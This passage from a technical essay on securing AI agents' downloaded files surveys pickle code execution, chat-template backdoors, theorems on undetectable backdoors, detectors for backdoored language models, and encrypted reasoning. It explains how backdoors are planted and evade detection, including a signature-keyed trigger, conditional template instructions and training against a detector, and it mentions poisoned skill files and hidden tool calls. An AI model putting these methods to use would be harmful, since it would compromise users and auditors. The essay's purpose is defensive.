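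A verifier is useful only if it is correct, and the eBPF verifier has had serious bugs. One, CVE-2020-8835, made it miscalculate the range of a variable after certain comparisons, so it accepted programs that could read and write kernel memory out of bounds. Another, CVE-2023-2163, made it skip a path that it wrongly treated as equivalent to one it had already checked. Because of such risks, many Linux distributions let only privileged users load eBPF programs, so they no longer rely on the verifier alone to stop untrusted code.

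WebAssembly has a smaller validator, but a runtime usually translates the program into machine code after validating it, and that translation can introduce errors. A 2023 bug in the Wasmtime runtime, CVE-2023-26489, miscalculated some memory addresses and let a valid program access memory outside its block. The processor ran a different form of the program from the one the validator had checked, which is the problem *WYSINWYX* described in 2005.

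Python has no equivalent check, so a team that wanted this kind of protection for the formatting skill would have to compile the formatter to WebAssembly or write it in another language.

### Cheaper proofs and the policy they prove

Fully proving real software correct used to take an enormous amount of work. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that proving the correctness of a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools. Few people would put that much work into verifying a text formatter. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the labor.

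Proof-carrying code suits an AI prover particularly well, because the receiver does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. If a model submits a mistaken proof, the checker rejects it and only time is lost, whereas a report that wrongly calls a compiled file clean looks just like a correct one. The receiver must still generate the statement to be proved, because a model that chose its own might prove something true but useless. The checker should also list every assumption in the proof, since a proof can assume what it was supposed to show. A second, independently written checker would protect against bugs in the first.

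With cheaper proofs, writing the policy becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose someone wants to prove that the formatter changes only spacing, capitals and punctuation. Let $K(x)$ be the text $x$ with everything removed except its letters and digits, and all letters in lower case. A natural policy is

$$K(\text{output}) = K(\text{input})$$

A model could probably prove that an honest version of `format_text` satisfies this policy. But a formatter that changed "take 1.5 mg" to "take 15 mg" would also satisfy it, because a decimal point is punctuation, so a correct proof would not guarantee a safe letter. The policy also covers only the output text. A formatter that tidied the letter perfectly but uploaded the user's passwords would pass unless a separate rule prohibited reading other files and using the network.

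No checker can find such gaps, because they are differences between the formula and what people wanted. People can look for them before they consider any program by writing down some results that should be allowed and some that should not, such as the altered dose, and testing whether the policy separates them. A model can suggest difficult cases, but someone who understands the task has to decide which results are acceptable. It helps if that person did not write the policy.

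This is still much less work than reading every file, because one policy can cover many programs. A rule that a program may read one named file, write one named file and do nothing else fits on one page, and it could apply to thousands of formatters, converters and spelling checkers. A rule for the presentation skill with the "backup" script is harder to write, because it would have to name the servers that each user trusts, and only the user can supply that list.

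## What can be done about files that have no readable source?

Suppose the formatting skill used a small language model instead of `utils.py` to fix punctuation. The agent would download a file of hundreds of millions of numbers, called weights, which training had adjusted until the model gave good answers. Nobody wrote those numbers, so there is no source for a decompiler to approximate. An adapter, a much smaller file of changes to another model's weights, is no easier to read. Agents also store encrypted data that only the model provider can read, which the provider returns and expects back later.

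Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two dangers in model files. The first is malicious code hidden in the file, which runs on the user's computer. Ordinary security practice handles this fairly well. The second is harmful behavior stored in the weights, which appears only under certain conditions.

### Code that runs when a model loads

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that Python turns an object into a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, and runs them when someone loads the file. Most opcodes put numbers and text in place. To rebuild complicated objects, other opcodes can look up a Python function by name and call it, and whoever writes the file chooses the function. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of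 a model file that begins with a command to delete everything on the computer. The command runs as soon as a developer loads the model.

The safetensors format has no opcodes. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. This removes the risk from the format itself, but the loading program could still have bugs, and a model's folder may also contain ordinary Python scripts.

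Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle-based files in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%) recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face. Older models keep the format in heavy use. *PickleBall* (2025) found that repositories with both pickle and safetensors copies had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Publishers often kept the pickle copy for older software. Many users may have loaded the safetensors copy instead, so the figure may overstate how many people ran a pickle.

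Hugging Face scans pickle files for malicious behavior, but a team can avoid depending on these scans by accepting only safetensors files. If a model exists only as a pickle, someone can convert it in a disposable sandbox and share the converted copy.

### The readable text beside the weights

A weights file can also contain text that people could read but seldom do, such as a chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text that the model receives, including markers for who wrote what. GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that software loads the template automatically and that anyone can change it with standard file-editing tools, without training a model.

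Templates can contain conditions, so an altered one could add an instruction to the prompt only when the user mentions a certain company. The weights would be identical to the original developer's, so testing them alone would not reveal the change. A reviewer can detect it by extracting the template and comparing it with the one the developer published, much as Funk compared the altered xz build file with Gnulib's.

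### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Harmful behavior in the weights is a much harder problem, and in some cases it is provably undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

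Let $h$ be the classifier that honest training produces and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\bigr| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $D$ outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows only polynomially in $\lambda$, so the definition still allows for a test that would succeed but take far too long to run in practice.

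The strength of the result depends on what the test may see. In the black-box version, it can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. The construction uses a digital signature:

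$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The main part of the application is $m$, and its least important digits are the signature $\sigma$. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test the classifier for years without finding an input that sets off the backdoor. An expert who studied the weights might notice the signature check but still could not find such an input.

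In the white-box version, the test can also read every weight and the training data. This result is narrower, applying only to two kinds of network that have a single hidden layer and start from random numbers. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the tampered numbers from honest ones, a test would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one kind of network, this is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

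In a later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the proofs to deeper networks and show that even unlimited computing time would barely help a detector. The networks must have a fixed random first layer and well-behaved later layers, and the backdoor makes very different inputs give nearly the same output. The paper also describes a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the 2022 lattice construction. People without the key can alter that classifier's answers more effectively than the attacker can with the key.

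*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies backdoors that an attacker adds to an existing model. The proof compares the altered model with a clean copy with random noise added to its weights. A defender who has the original file can therefore tell that someone changed the model, but not whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise.

The theorems do not show that ordinary language models contain such backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues mention one construction that applies to some language models, but they consider it far from practical. In that construction, even the models without backdoors must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

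### What detectors find in language models

Most research on language models studies a cruder attack. The attacker trains the model on examples in which a trigger phrase leads to bad behavior, and the model learns the connection. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for such models, which works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and samples its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of the training examples that installed the backdoor.
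2. It collects text fragments that recur in this output.
3. It scores each fragment by whether the model processes it separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes unusually predictable, and whether the output differs from the normal answer.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it often works too.

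Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary training also produces large values for some tokens, so the method compares each value with those from a few clean models:

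$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the suspect's value for token $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of that value across the clean models. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained on 20 statistics of an adapter's weight changes. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues searched for the trigger, assuming that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as answer harmful requests.

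| Method | Backdoored models | Result | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Fixed response to a trigger | 36 of 41 detected | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft's scanner | Insecure code after a trigger | 5 of 6 detected | Not given |
| Khilar | Small models that agree with users' mistakes after a trigger | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters for three model families | 150 of 150 detected | 0 of 150 |
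| Hughes and colleagues | Models that answer harmful requests after a trigger | 42% of triggers recovered | Not given |

These rates come from easy conditions. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and response, and the researchers had made 39 of them. The adapter classifier had trained on 500 labeled adapters per model family, with the same two triggers as in the test. The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%, by the formula used earlier for compiled code. For the adapter classifier, the limit is about 2%. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, so even a 2% rate would mean 54,000 false alarms if every model were clean.

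To test an attacker who knew the detection method, Khilar trained models with an added penalty for leaving the telltale statistic in their weights. The method then found none of the triggers, although the backdoors worked every time and the models were just as accurate on normal questions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about their classifier.

Researchers disagree about whether a defender can find a backdoor without knowing its purpose. Hughes and colleagues argue that a well-made backdoor cannot be found this way, partly because every model has countless harmless habits that certain phrases set off. Microsoft's scanner, an apparent counterexample, still needs some idea of what to look for, because its last step uses one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code. It also relies on the model having memorized the attacker's examples. In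 *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model of their own.

One alternative is to train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. On eight backdoored models, this method ranked prompts related to the trigger far higher than chance. An auditor can use the ranking to decide which prompts to investigate first, but the ranking alone can't show that a model has a backdoor, because a clean model would also have highest-ranking prompts.

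A search for a trigger can also find other prompts instead. Hughes and colleagues tried a standard prompt-optimization method, which produced general-purpose jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) but never the planted trigger. The 42% came from a different method that measured how each token affected the weights involved in refusal. The same team's *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

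Finding the trigger does not repair the model either. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Complete removal is an unsolved problem, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors.

### Why these results do not contradict the theorem

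The theorem shows that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. In the theorem, the attacker designs the classifier or its random numbers around a cryptographic secret. In the language-model tests, the model instead had to learn its backdoor from examples, which leaves traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes the difference precise. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the attacker's set of labeled examples. Training on $S$ gives a backdoored model, and $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires on $x$. Together they form a program that recognizes triggers:

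$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x) \approx V(x)$$

If the attack works, the model has learned $V$ from the training examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could train a model the same way to learn $V$. If $V$ is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic signature check would be, the attacker cannot install it this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

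This offers limited reassurance, because someone who has just downloaded a model usually has no examples of its trigger. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly, and the person downloading the file can't tell from it which kind of attacker made it.

### Encrypted reasoning and compacted conversations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they work better on long tasks if they can see that reasoning again later. The customer's software therefore stores it in encrypted form between requests. Anthropic describes the signature field in Claude's responses as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer must return unchanged. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for Gemini, and OpenAI's API has one too.

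The encryption hides the reasoning from the customer and its reviewers, but not from the provider. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna looked for the model's reasoning in Claude Code's session logs and found a 600-character signature but no text. The customer can get a summary, but AWS's *Extended thinking* tells customers who want the full text from Claude 4 models to contact their account team.

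Providers have practical reasons for this design. Some customers do not allow the provider to keep their data, so the provider has to send them the model's state and get it back. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the field also lets the provider verify that Claude generated the reasoning, which stops anyone else from inserting their own. Providers presumably also want to keep competitors from training models on the reasoning.

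When a conversation gets too long, OpenAI's software can compact it by replacing most of it with a shorter version. seratch (2025), in a proposed change to OpenAI's agent software, explains that everything except the user's messages becomes a single encrypted item. If an agent reads a poisoned SKILL.md and the conversation is then compacted, a reviewer cannot tell from the stored item whether the malicious instruction survived. The encryption shows where the item came from, but a genuine item can still contain an instruction the model picked up from a bad file.

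Customers can still record most of what matters for an investigation: the user's messages, every file and tool result the agent received, every tool call with its arguments, and the visible answers. They should save these before compaction, along with a hash of each encrypted item, so they can later show which item went back to the provider. They should also record which model produced each item because, according to Google Cloud, if a request includes reasoning from an incompatible Gemini model, the request succeeds but the service leaves that reasoning out.

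A customer can test what an encrypted item contributes by repeating a step with and without it and comparing the agent's actions. AWS says that reasoning must be sent back to the model only when the model is using tools, so the test is easy in other cases. It takes several runs because the model's answers vary even when the input stays the same. For sensitive work, the customer can avoid compaction and start a new session from a plain-text summary that a person has read. The agent may lose some useful details, but the reviewer sees exactly what it will start with.

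### What the remaining options establish

| Option | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model signing | These are the files the signer released | How the model behaves |
| Retraining from documented data | The weights came from that data and procedure | Whether the data was poisoned |
| Behavioral testing | What the model did on the tested inputs | What it does on all others |
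| Limited permissions | The most the model can do, if the limits hold | Bad answers within those limits |
| Refusal to load | This file cannot cause harm | Whether the replacement is safer |

Model signing uses the same kind of signatures as other software. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model's folder, including the template and any adapter, and signs the list. This would expose a template that somebody changed after release. But people often download a third party's compressed version, which the developer's signature does not cover. A team can instead make its own compressed copy from the signed original.

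Retraining is the closest equivalent to building from source. It is affordable for a small adapter but not for a large model. The team should use the weights it trained rather than check them against the published file, because small differences between computers can prevent an exact match. It also has to choose the random numbers used in training. In the white-box construction, the attacker follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with those numbers, so a proof that the procedure ran correctly would not expose the backdoor.

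Behavioral tests of an agent have to cover its actions as well as its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) studies models with a backdoor that makes hidden tool calls while the user gets the same reply as usual. A tester who read only the replies would miss these calls, but a log of tool calls would show them if the test triggered the backdoor. Software that checks each call before it runs is also useful, because it doesn't need the model's weights or training data.

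For a few tasks, a user can make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, build on an idea that is easiest to see with a linear function, for which

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

The user picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random by itself, so a trigger hidden in $x$ never reaches the model. This depends on the mathematical structure of the task. It doesn't work for a task like tidying a letter, because adding random noise to a letter doesn't produce another letter for the model to tidy.

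A simpler safeguard for the formatting model is to use a few lines of ordinary code to check each result against the earlier rule that letters and digits must stay unchanged. This is easier than proving that the model will always follow the rule. If the model also runs in a sandbox with no network access or credentials, it can damage little except punctuation. A lost decimal point can still do harm, so a team that only needs tidy spacing would do better to reject the model and keep `utils.py`, which a person can read.
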